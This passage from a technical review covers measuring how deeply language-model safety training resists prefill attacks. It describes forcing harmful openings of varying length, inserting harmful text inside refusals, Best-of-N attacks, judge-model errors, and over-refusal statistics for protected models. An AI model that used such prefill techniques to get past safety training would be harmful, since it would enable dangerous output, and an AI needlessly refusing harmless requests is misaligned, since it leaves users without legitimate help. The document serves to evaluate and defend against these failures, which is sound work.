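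Every model produced harmful output more often after a forced start of 100 tokens than after one of 50. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was about five times as high at 75 tokens as at 50, as one would expect if training had protected the model only up to the length used in training. The other two models showed no such sharp increase. Their rates were already rising between 25 and 50 tokens, so some of the increase may have come from having more harmful text to overcome.

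A developer who knows the length of the longest harmful opening in the training data should test at one, two, five and ten times that length. An outside tester usually doesn't know that length and has to keep increasing k until reaching the end of the harmful answers. Qi has published recovery-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B on Hugging Face, so anyone can run longer sweeps on them.

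The sweep also has to use the exact version of the model that people will run. After Zhang and colleagues trained the recovery-trained Gemma for 50 more steps on ordinary, harmless instructions, its refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from about 90% to 10%.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

In all these tests, the harmful text comes at the very beginning of the answer. Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when it comes later. For each request they took a refusal r and a harmful answer h, then chose a random position i in the refusal. They kept the first i tokens of the refusal, added the first q tokens of the harmful answer, and let the model continue from there. The model's input is therefore

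x, r₁ … rᵢ, h₁ … h_q.

An ordinary prefill is the case i = 0, so the sweep by length is one row of a larger test that also varies the position of the harmful text.

The experiment compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. One had extra training on plain refusals, one had learned to refuse after a 50-token harmful start, and one had learned to resume a refusal interrupted by 50 harmful tokens. The table gives attack success rates by the length of the harmful text.

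| Extra training | Position of harmful text in test | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | Start | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Plain refusals | Inside refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Harmful start | Start | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Harmful start | Inside refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Harm inside refusal | Start | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
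| Harm inside refusal | Inside refusal | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

For the model trained on plain refusals, the position of the harmful text made almost no difference. An earlier refusal, often a fairly long one, gave no protection once the harmful text appeared. This fits Lyu and colleagues' argument that a model tends to continue whatever kind of text came last.

Position mattered much more for the model trained on harmful starts. Its attack success rate was 13 to 15 points higher when the harmful text came inside a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B with the same training also did worse on the insertion test at every length. Testing only with prefills would have overestimated the safety of these models. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is an incomplete goal and training should teach models to break off harmful text wherever it appears. Park and Kim (2026) also propose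 simulating disturbances in the middle of an answer during training, according to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

The evidence supports a second axis, but it doesn't show that depth is unimportant. Training on harmful starts alone cut the insertion test's success rate at 50 tokens from 80.4% to 22.3%, so most of the benefit carried over to positions the model had never practised on. Training on insertions may also have done better because it used harder examples. For each example, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 random positions and used the one where the model most favoured the harmful continuation, while the training on harmful starts included no such search. On Gemma-2-9B, training on insertions did worse against ordinary prefills than training on harmful starts, with a success rate at 100 tokens of 29.2% compared with 22.6%.

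The scoring is another reason for caution. An attack counted as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase from a set list. A model that has already refused might return to safe text, such as a warning or an offer of help, without repeating any of those phrases. Inserting a harmless passage of the same length at the same position would show how often this happens.

The insertion test also has limited relevance to attacks on ordinary models, because anyone who can insert words in the middle of a refusal can put them at the start of the answer instead, which works about as well and takes less effort. The test is most informative for models trained to resist prefills.

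Lyu and colleagues report rates by the length of the harmful text but average over all its positions in the refusal. Because the positions are random, that average mostly reflects harmful text that comes late. In a 300-token refusal, only about one position in thirty falls within the first ten tokens. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model recovers more easily after ten tokens of refusal or after two hundred.

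Using fixed positions would address this. For example, a tester could use all 16 combinations of i = 0, 10, 50 and 200 with q = 10, 25, 50 and 100. Every refusal in the set would need to be at least 200 tokens long, or the later positions would cover a different set of requests from the earlier ones. Qi and colleagues print one Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal that has 325 tokens, but many newer models refuse in a sentence or two, so the tester would need smaller values of i for those models.

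## Judging the continuations

Every point on a depth curve depends on how continuations are judged harmful or harmless. A full sweep produces thousands of continuations, so testers usually use software to classify them. Some studies count refusals and others count harmful answers, but a continuation can be both a refusal and a harmful answer, or neither.

### Between refusing and causing harm

After a forced start, a model may write incoherent text, drift to a harmless subject, or warn the reader and then comply. The table compares what a keyword rule would record with what the text contains.

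| Continuation | Keyword rule | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in stock phrases | Refusal | No |
| Refusal in other words | No refusal | No |
| Incoherent text | No refusal | No |
| Harmless change of subject | No refusal | No |
| Warning, then compliance | Depends on the wording of the warning | Yes |
| Apology, then compliance | Refusal | Yes |
| Harmful text, then a refusal | Refusal, if it comes early enough | Yes, up to the refusal |

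The recovery rate depends on how early a model must turn back to count as recovered. For the attack success rate, the tester has to decide in advance how to count harmful text that ends in a refusal. Struppek and colleagues count it as a successful attack, even when the harmful text is in the model's reasoning and the refusal is in its final answer.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed ALIGNBEAM, which steers the first few tokens of a less safe model's answer using the token probabilities of a safer one. They scored each answer with both a keyword rule that looks for 22 phrases and a separate judge model that classifies the answer as harmful or not. On AdvBench, the rule found refusals in 17.5% of answers from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the judge classified 52.5% as not harmful. Chawla and colleagues attribute the gap to incoherent and repetitive answers.

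On JailbreakBench, the gap for the same model was reversed. The rule counted 30.0% of answers as refusals, but the judge rated only 11.0% as safe. The two benchmarks use different judge models, which may explain part of the reversal. But the rule's list also includes "illegal" and "harmful", which can easily appear in an answer that complies.

The keyword rule and the judge disagreed most when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as the safer model. On AdvBench, the rule found refusals in 7.1% of answers, while the judge rated 99.6% safe. The rule missed Llama's polite refusals because their wording was not on its list. A tester who relied on the rule would have concluded that ALIGNBEAM made the model less safe, since the rule found refusals in 17.5% of answers without it.

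### Judges in use

The 50-token keyword search that Zhang and colleagues use takes little compute, and anyone can reproduce it exactly. It works the same way at every prefill length, so it can show a trend within one model fairly well. Comparisons between models are riskier, because one model may use the listed phrases more than another.

Qi and colleagues avoid the problem with wording by using GPT-4's grades, but their result depends heavily on the threshold, which is the highest of five grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 study of judge models, also uses five levels but counts everything from level 3 upwards as harmful. Level 3 covers answers that give some relevant information with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. Such answers would not raise the attack success rate if only the top grade counted. Testers can keep the grades and draw the depth curve at two thresholds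 to see how much the choice of threshold matters.

Struppek and colleagues use two guard models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The first, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, follows a written policy and rates from 0 to 5 how much the response would help someone cause harm. The researchers divide this rating by 5, so their threshold of 0.8 requires a rating of at least 4. The second, Qwen3Guard, gives only a yes or no, which they score as 1 or 0. They use the lower of the two scores, so an attack succeeds only if both scores reach the threshold.

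Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more harmful outputs. Suppose each judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and clears 95% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Both will flag 81% of harmful outputs and only 0.25% of harmless ones. But two judges often fail on the same texts, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller. Struppek and colleagues call their combined rate a conservative lower bound. It can't exceed the rate from either judge alone, but it can exceed the true rate if both judges flag the same harmless outputs.

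False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, a model that never produced anything harmful would still appear to fail on 25% of requests if each had 115 independent attempts. With a rate of 5%, it would appear to fail on nearly all of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request and keeps the output most likely to be harmful. Much of the attack's apparent success came from harmless outputs that the judge had misclassified as harmful.

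Struppek and colleagues inspected some outputs by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which did not appear to affect the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful instructions were factually correct.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't measure how useful an answer would be to an attacker. GPT-5.2 therefore compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. In each pair, one answer came from a successful prefill attack and the other from a version of the same model with its safeguards removed. GPT-5.2 preferred the prefilled answer in 86.9% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b, but preferred the answer from the version without safeguards in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct. Both models had success rates above 90% with the best kind of prefill, so the success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

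### Whether the judge should see the prefill

Struppek and colleagues show the judges only the request and the text the model wrote. If the judges also saw the prefill, they might flag a response for harmful words the attacker supplied. With long prefills, this could make almost every continuation look harmful, including an immediate refusal.

Zhang and colleagues did show the prefill to the guard models in their experiments, because they were testing the guards as defences, and a defence should block an answer that already contains 500 tokens of harmful text. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian blocked between 91% and 99.6% of these answers, depending on the benchmark. These percentages do not show what a model would have written next, so they are not evidence that the guards can judge continuations.

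Hiding the prefill may also cause the judge to miss harmful continuations. A continuation often begins in the middle of a sentence or a list, and it may refer to something that only the prefill names. A judge that sees "repeat this with the second one" has little basis for deciding whether the text is harmful. The judge may miss more harmful continuations as the prefill supplies more of the context.

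Even with the prefill hidden, the judge still sees the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a guard model that checks answers as they appear, notes that nearly every harmful response in typical datasets is harmful from its first token. A guard can therefore score well on these datasets by judging the request and ignoring the answer. In a depth test every request is harmful, so a guard that does this would also flag the continuations in which the model recovered.

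Testers can measure these problems using the harmful answers they already have:

1. Put a plain refusal after each harmful prefill and give it to the judge in the same format as a real continuation. Anything the judge flags is a false alarm caused by the request or the prefill.
2. Replace the refusal with the rest of the original harmful answer. Anything the judge clears is a miss, provided that the remaining text really is harmful.
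3. Repeat both checks at several prefill lengths, with the prefill visible and with it hidden.

If the judge does badly with the prefill hidden, the tester can show it the whole answer, mark where the model's own text begins and ask about that part only. The first check will show whether the judge follows this instruction. But stock refusals are easier to recognise than most harmless continuations, so the tester still needs a sample labelled by people even if the judge passes these checks.

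### How accurate the judges are

Published accuracy varies widely between guard models and between test sets. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) compares guard models on six sets of answers using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100. A guard model gets a high F1 score only if it flags most of the harmful answers and most of the answers it flags are harmful.

| Guard model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Average F1 |
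|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 64.2 | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 45.2 | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42.5 | 88.9 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 44.2 | 86.3 | 62.3 |

All four judges scored highest on answers to XSTest, a set of requests that mostly test for over-refusal, and lowest on the collection labelled SRLHF. A judge's score on one collection therefore poorly predicts its score on another. The newer Llama Guard scored slightly worse on average than the older one.

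Accuracy can fall much further on answers produced by attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on 6,642 outputs labelled by people. The outputs came from four open-weight models given 100 HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One of them was the HarmBench classifier. According to Chawla and colleagues, its developers had reported about 93% agreement with people.

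These results are compatible, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify and make up a large part of an ordinary test. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the difficult cases. None of the five attacks used a prefill, which probably produces more of these difficult, half-compliant outputs than a plain request does, so neither 93% nor near-chance accuracy is a safe assumption for a depth test.

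Continuations are also incomplete answers, and judges trained on complete ones may judge them less accurately. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found "a clear drop" in performance when a classifier trained on complete responses judged partial ones. Training on partial responses largely solved this, and the resulting monitor caught over 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tested a version of Qwen3Guard that checks each token as it appears. In nearly 86% of cases, its first warning fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the unsafe content.

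But these partial answers were missing their endings, whereas hiding the prefill removes the beginning, which may contain the introduction, the topic and the first steps. A judge that does well on the first kind of text may not do well on the second, so a tester still needs people to label some of the continuations.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often the judge is wrong, simple algebra gives a better estimate of the true rate. Let θ be the true share of harmful outputs, q₁ the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and q₀ the share of harmless outputs that it clears. The judge flags some harmful outputs correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so the rate p that the tester observes is, on average,

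p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to judge models and credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs, clears 95% of harmless ones and flags 10% of all outputs. The estimate of the true rate is

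(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85 = 5.9%.

In 1,000 outputs, about 59 would be harmful, and the judge would catch 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 941 harmless outputs, so nearly half of the 100 apparent successes would be false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. In this example that gives 5.3%, because it removes the false alarms but does not add the harmful outputs the judge missed.

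The correction can change the shape of a depth curve. This table shows its effect on the example above and on several rates that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The error rates are hypothetical, and both columns assume that the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs.

| Observed rate | Corrected, if the judge clears 95% of harmless outputs | Corrected, if it clears 99% |
|---|---|---|
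| 2.8% (5-token prefill, recovery training) | Below zero | 2.0% |
| 4.5% (40-token prefill, recovery training) | Below zero | 3.9% |
| 10.0% (example above) | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| 42.1% (5-token prefill, original model) | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| 57.0% (40-token prefill, original model) | 61.2% | 62.9% |

A judge that clears 95% of harmless outputs would flag 5% even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Any observed rate under 5% therefore becomes negative after correction, and the tester should report zero with a margin of error. GPT-4 probably gives few harmless outputs the highest grade, so the 99% column may be more accurate for Qi and colleagues' results. With either column, the difference between the original and recovery-trained models remains large. The small rise from 2.8% to 4.5% is much less certain, because a slight change in the judge's false-alarm rate could produce it.

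The judge's error rates are themselves estimates. To obtain them, a tester needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs labelled by both people and the judge. With m₁ harmful outputs and m₀ harmless ones in that set, and n outputs in the main test, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For the 10% example with 330 outputs and 100 calibration labels of each kind, this gives a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points. The corrected rate is 5.9%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 12%. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so extra labels on harmless outputs help most when the attack success rate is low. Splitting the same 200 labels into 180 harmless outputs and 20 harmful ones would reduce the margin to about 5.3 points.

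The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. If a judge catches 55% of harmful outputs and clears 55% of harmless ones, the denominator is 0.10, and a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and notes that using one calibration set for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

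A depth sweep assumes that the judge's error rates are the same at every prefill length. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 60% at every length, but the judge catches 90% of harmful continuations after a short prefill and only 70% after a long one. If it correctly labels 95% of harmless continuations at both lengths, the observed rate falls from 56% to 44%. The model would seem to recover better from longer harmful openings, even though its true attack success rate is constant. Calibration labels from at least a short, a medium and a long prefill would reveal the change in the judge's accuracy.

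### Checking for over-refusal

Testers also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests and whether it abandons harmless answers partway through, because a model that broke off every answer after a few words would be useless but still have a perfect depth curve.

XSTest is often used for the first check. It contains harmless requests with words that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, along with some harmful requests for contrast. Only refusals of the harmless requests count as over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Gemma-2-9B with several kinds of protection. The table also gives refusals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and after a 500-token harmful prefill.

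| Protection | Refusals after harmful prefill (AdvBench) | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.4% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Self-check prompt | 99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 1.3% | 13.2% |

On these figures, recovery training made Gemma-2-9B much more likely to refuse after a harmful start without making it refuse more harmless requests. Yet Zhang and colleagues write that deep alignment "substantially increases over-refusal", often to double-digit rates. Gemma's over-refusal rate after recovery training was in double digits, at 12.8%, but the ordinary model's was higher. Their claim therefore conflicts with the printed results for Gemma, though it fits the other model they tested, Llama-2-7B, for which they report more over-refusal after recovery training.

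The self-check prompt asks the model whether its answer so far is harmful. It raised refusals on XSTest by 6.6 percentage points, partly because of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues repeated the check during each answer and counted an over-refusal if any check flagged the answer as harmful, so a long answer had several chances to be flagged. This scoring is realistic if a developer would use the check in the same way, but the over-refusal rate will depend on how often the check runs.

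One set of harmless requests is not enough to test for false alarms. Llama Guard 4 flagged almost nothing on XSTest, where false alarms are supposed to be most likely, but flagged 13.2% of answers to ordinary knowledge questions.

Neither set alone shows whether a model abandons harmless answers partway through, because the model writes each answer from the beginning. Evaluators can test this by using the first k tokens of complete harmless answers as prefills and counting how often the model breaks off. Some of these answers should share topics and vocabulary with the harmful ones, such as an explanation of how hospitals store toxic drugs, and the prefill lengths should match those in the harmful sweep. If a model breaks off 60% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones at k = 100, it distinguishes between them. If it breaks off 60% of both, it has learned to stop after about that much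 text, whatever the subject.

Zhang and colleagues ran XSTest and seven ordinary benchmarks with prefills of up to 600 tokens. They report that recovery training increased false alarms and became less stable as the prefill grew longer. Their broader statement about over-refusal may refer to this effect, which the XSTest column above could not show. Their harmful prefills went up to 2,500 tokens, so those longer than 600 have no matching check for false alarms.

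### The forced-refusal baseline

Qi and colleagues found that forcing a base model to open with a refusal makes it look much safer. Any method that claims to improve safety should therefore beat this simple baseline when over-refusal is also measured. Chawla and colleagues tested the baseline on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, starting each answer with "I cannot comply with that request because". The judge rated 99.0% of the answers on AdvBench safe, compared with 52.5% without the forced phrase.

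On OR-Bench-Toxic, refusals rose from 12.3% to 59.5%. Much of this increase may be correct behaviour, because OR-Bench's creators included this set of harmful requests to catch models that comply with everything. Chawla and colleagues instead treat the increase as over-refusal and describe the requests as harmless ones that look harmful. Their other two sets measure over-refusal more clearly. Refusals rose from 10.0% to 29.0% on the harmless half of JailbreakBench, and from 11.0% to 23.7% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

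Even these figures probably understate over-refusal. The keyword list includes "I cannot", so every answer would have counted as a refusal if the forced phrase had been included. The rates must therefore describe only the text that followed it. Every answer to a harmless question would still have begun by declining, even in the 71% of JailbreakBench cases that the rule did not count as refusals. When the forced words are visible to users, the over-refusal check should include them.

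ALIGNBEAM did only slightly better than the fixed phrase on harmless requests, with refusal rates of 26.0% and 22.3% on the same two sets. By the keyword rule, it also refused slightly fewer AdvBench requests, 94.4% compared with 97.7%.

### Checking general ability

Safety training can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse. Qi and colleagues checked for this with AlpacaEval, which gives a model ordinary instructions and compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Llama-2-7B-Chat won 51.8% of the comparisons before recovery training and 49.5% after it.

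The loss is small, but the test was fairly easy to pass because part of the training had the model reproduce its original answers to ordinary instructions. AlpacaEval also has no harmful openings and is not designed to provoke false refusals, so the result is little evidence about over-refusal on sensitive subjects. Tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge would show whether the training had damaged more specific abilities.

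An ability test is only informative if the model runs with the same settings as in the safety test. Chawla and colleagues report that ALIGNBEAM reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on both GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (a medical test). But they measured safety by generating three candidate answers and having a judge choose the safest, whereas they measured ability with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt. The medical model also started at only 13.1% on MedQA, so a drop would be hard to detect.

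A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a prefill can itself make a model less capable. Struppek and colleagues put their 23 kinds of prefill in front of answers to mathematics problems. For gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning left empty, nearly all of them lowered accuracy, by between 10 and 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2%. Skipping the reasoning probably caused much of this, since a prefill that imitated the model's usual reasoning lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy with most kinds of prefill, but did worse with those that scrambled the text, which also tended to have low attack success rates. A model that fails to continue a scrambled harmful answer may therefore be confused rather than safe, and trying the same prefill on a harmless problem can help testers tell which.

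## Measuring recovery after a harmful start

An attack success rate measures how often a model produces harmful output, but not whether the model stops partway. If any harmful text counts as a success, a model that stops after one harmful sentence scores the same as one that finishes the answer. A recovery rate is the share of continuations in which the model turns away from harmful content it was made to start. Testers can also measure how much harmful text the model produces before it turns away, and whether it returns to the harmful content afterwards.

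The two rates do not have to add up to 100%, because a continuation can count as both harmful and a recovery, or as neither.

### The C2-Eval benchmark

C2-Eval, the set of 500 requests from Xu and colleagues, measures recovery directly. The tester prefills the first k tokens of a harmful answer and samples 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens each. GPT-4o then reads the request and the answer, with a mark where the model's own text begins, and decides whether the model corrects course after that mark. If cᵢ(k) is the number of corrected continuations for request i, the score at length k is

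Corr@k = (1/500) × Σᵢ cᵢ(k) / 20.

The overall score is the plain average of Corr@10, Corr@20 and so on up to Corr@80. Scoring one model therefore requires 500 × 20 × 8 = 80,000 continuations.

Xu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Corr@10 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96.4 | 96.3 |
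| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 66.6 | 61.6 |
| ChatGLM4 9B | 55.6 | 38.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 31.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21.0 | 10.3 |

Model size does not predict the score. Qwen2 7B recovered far more often than Qwen2 72B, which did little better than Vicuna, a model with no known safety training. The sampling settings may have widened these gaps, because a low top-p, 0.7 here, favours whichever kind of continuation is already more likely.

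The judge's errors matter most at the bottom of the table. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's decisions and found that it marked a correction in 14.6% of the cases without one and missed 15.4% of the real ones. A model that never recovered would therefore score about 15, which is roughly what Vicuna scored. Adjusting for these error rates lowers Qwen2 72B's score from 18.2 to about 5. The same adjustment puts Llama-3-Instruct above 100, which is impossible, so the error rates cannot be the same for every model. The scores are reliable enough to show a large gap between the top and bottom models, but not to rank the lowest four.

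A high score on C2-Eval also did not guarantee resistance to other prefills. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a prefill attack succeeded 86.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 30.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though Llama-3 scored higher on C2-Eval. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* also found success rates above 80% for Llama3-8B, even after its own safety training. These tests used different requests, openings and judges, and GPT-4o may have accepted a brief warning as a correction where another judge would still have found harmful content. A nearly flat score close to 100 can also come from the template error that reopens the model's turn after the prefill.

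### Why recovery can rise with length

For several models, recovery became rarer as the opening got longer, as one would expect. For Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna it fell at first and then rose. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations:

- A longer opening gives the model more evidence that the answer is harmful.
- Some models add a warning only after they have given the harmful content. When the opening already contains most of that content, the warning arrives sooner and falls within the 32 tokens examined.

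To separate these explanations, they let both models write up to 256 tokens. Recovery rose at every prefill length, which means many corrections had been arriving too late to count. But the curves still sloped upwards overall, which suggests that late corrections are not the whole explanation.

They then applied a stricter test, asking GPT-4o whether the model corrected itself before completing the harmful response. They call these corrections timely and later ones delayed. In one of their examples, the model finishes explaining a theft before adding that stealing is illegal. This happens within 32 tokens, so it counts as a recovery in the main score, even though the reader already has the information. As k increased, the share of corrections that were timely fell almost continuously for both models and both window lengths. Vicuna's corrections were delayed more often than Llama-2-Chat's.

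The recovery rate can therefore rise with k even as fewer recoveries come early enough to be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recovers in 60% of continuations at k = 10 and 70% at k = 80, but the share of those recoveries that are timely drops from 80% to 40%. Timely recoveries then fall from 48% of all continuations to 28%.

The way C2-Eval selects its answers may add to the effect. Its harmful answers must be longer than 80 tokens, but some may be only slightly longer. At k = 80, such an answer is almost finished, and a warning is a natural way to end it. Testers could check this by plotting recovery against the share of the answer that the opening contains, as well as against the opening's length in tokens.

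More recent work may explain why recovery usually gets harder. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked two internal signals, one associated with harmfulness and the other with refusal, as models read a harmful prefill. Both weakened, but by the end of the prefill only the refusal signal had dropped to its usual level for harmless text. This suggests that a model can still detect that an answer is harmful after its tendency to refuse has faded, so extra evidence of harm would not necessarily help it recover. The experiments did not include Llama-2-Chat or Vicuna, so they do not settle why the curves for those two models rise.

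### Choosing the scoring window

The scoring window m is the number of continuation tokens that the tester examines. Its length can change the recovery rate more than the model does. As an illustration, suppose a model has a constant 1% chance of turning back at each token. The share of continuations that recover within m tokens is

1 − 0.99ᵐ.

This gives 27.5% for m = 32 and 92.4% for m = 256. The 50-token window that Zhang and colleagues used would give 39.5%. The model is the same in all three cases, so recovery rates from studies that use different windows are not directly comparable.

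A single window also cannot show how recovery develops. A second model might turn back at the first token in 27.5% of continuations and never later. Both models would score 27.5% at m = 32, but at m = 256 the first would score 92.4% and the second still 27.5%. Which model is safer depends on the harm. The first eventually stops nearly every answer but writes an average of 99 harmful tokens before it turns back, while the second stops 27.5% of answers immediately and completes the rest.

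Testers can avoid choosing a single window by generating long continuations and recording where the model first turns away from the harmful answer in each. They can then calculate the recovery rate for any shorter window from the same data. A model that finishes its answer without turning away did not recover, but if the length limit cuts the answer off, the tester knows only that the model had not recovered by then. Counting these cut-off answers as failures can make eventual recovery look rarer than it is.

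In real models, the chance of recovery varies from token to token. Corrections often start with a new sentence, so recoveries will cluster just after full stops. It helps to report how many sentences and tokens the model wrote before recovering and, most importantly, whether they contained any new harmful information.

### Checking for relapse

C2-Eval evaluates only the first 32 tokens, so a model that apologises and then resumes the harmful answer at token 40 counts as recovered. Lyu and colleagues found that an earlier refusal does little to stop ordinary models from continuing inserted harmful text, but they did not measure how often models return to such text unprompted.

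Measuring this takes a longer continuation and a second label. After the first turn, the tester lets the model write to the end of its answer and checks whether any harmful information appears after the turn. The lasting recovery rate is then

share that recover × share of those that do not relapse.

If 80% of continuations recover and a quarter of those relapse, only 60% recover for good. The tester should report both the recovery rate and the relapse rate, because a model that seldom recovers needs different training from one that recovers and then relapses.

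Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, came close to testing for relapse directly. They started each answer with text that refused the request and then offered to give the harmful information anyway. Their recovery-trained model stayed safe on every request they tried. Because the researchers supplied the relapse themselves, this shows that the model can recover from a forced relapse, but not that it never relapses on its own.

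A model can also relapse over the course of a conversation. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) defines recovery as the first safe reply after an unsafe one, and separates cases in which the user's next message is safe from cases in which it is unsafe. A safe reply to a safe message is weak evidence of recovery, because the user may have changed the subject. The paper also counts conversations with more than one recovery, in which the model must have become unsafe again after it first recovered.

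### Young's definition of a recoverable model

C2-Eval counts corrections in sampled text. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, instead defines recovery through the probability of the next token. He starts with a set R of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", which indicate that the model is trying to turn back, and a collection Q of harmful openings. A model is recoverable at depth T if

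P(next token is in R | request and opening) ≥ ε

at every position from 1 to T, for almost all openings in Q. The number ε is the smallest chance of recovery that the tester will accept. Unlike an average over prefill lengths, this definition does not allow good results at short lengths to make up for bad ones at long lengths.

Young also works out what would happen if training penalised a model for failing to recover. His result uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. If the base model chooses a recovery token with probability p₀ and the penalty at that position has strength β, the best possible trained model has probability p*, where

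log(p* / (1 − p*)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + β.

The penalty adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability, so it multiplies the odds by e^β, which is about 148 for β = 5. A starting probability of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, so the new odds are about 0.149 and the new probability is 12.9%.

The table illustrates how much the starting chance matters, assuming β = 5 and the same chance at every token.

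| Chance per token before | Chance per token after | Recovery within 32 tokens before | Recovery within 32 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 60.0% | 27.5% | Over 99.9% |

A small change in the chance of turning back at each token can add up to a large change over a whole sentence. But if the base model hardly ever turns back from some kind of harmful text, it will usually continue even under a fairly strong penalty. Young makes a similar point about openings so deep in a harmful answer that the base model can almost never recover.

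The penalty can also weaken with position. If it starts at β = 5 and shrinks by 1% with each token, it falls to about 1.85 by token 100 and raises the 0.1% chance to only 0.6%. A model trained this way would recover well from short harmful openings but badly from long ones.

The formula describes an ideal in which training can set the probabilities after each opening separately. In a real model the same weights produce every token, and Young leaves open whether a model of limited size could come close to the ideal for all harmful openings. The formula also applies only at positions where the text so far determines how harmful the answer is.

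As a measure of recovery, the definition has several gaps:

- It does not cover relapse. A model can write "Sorry" and then continue the harmful answer.
- It misses recovery in other words. A model might change the subject or give safe advice without using any token in R.
- It can count harmful text as recovery. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which is common in text of every kind.
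- It ignores the quality of the turn. Young notes that breaking off midway may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer with proper context.

Testers cannot check almost all harmful openings, but they can take a few hundred and report the share for which the probability of a recovery token stays above ε at every tested position. Reading the model's continuations of the same openings would show how often a recovery token leads to an actual recovery.

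### How researchers have tested recovery training

Xu and colleagues trained on rankings of answers, rather than on harmful starts followed by refusals as Qi and colleagues did. For each of 50,000 requests, they prepared six answers: a complete refusal, four answers that switched to a refusal after roughly one, two, three and four fifths of the harmful text, and the complete harmful answer. They trained the model to prefer the answer with less harmful text in every possible pair, for 750,000 comparisons in all.

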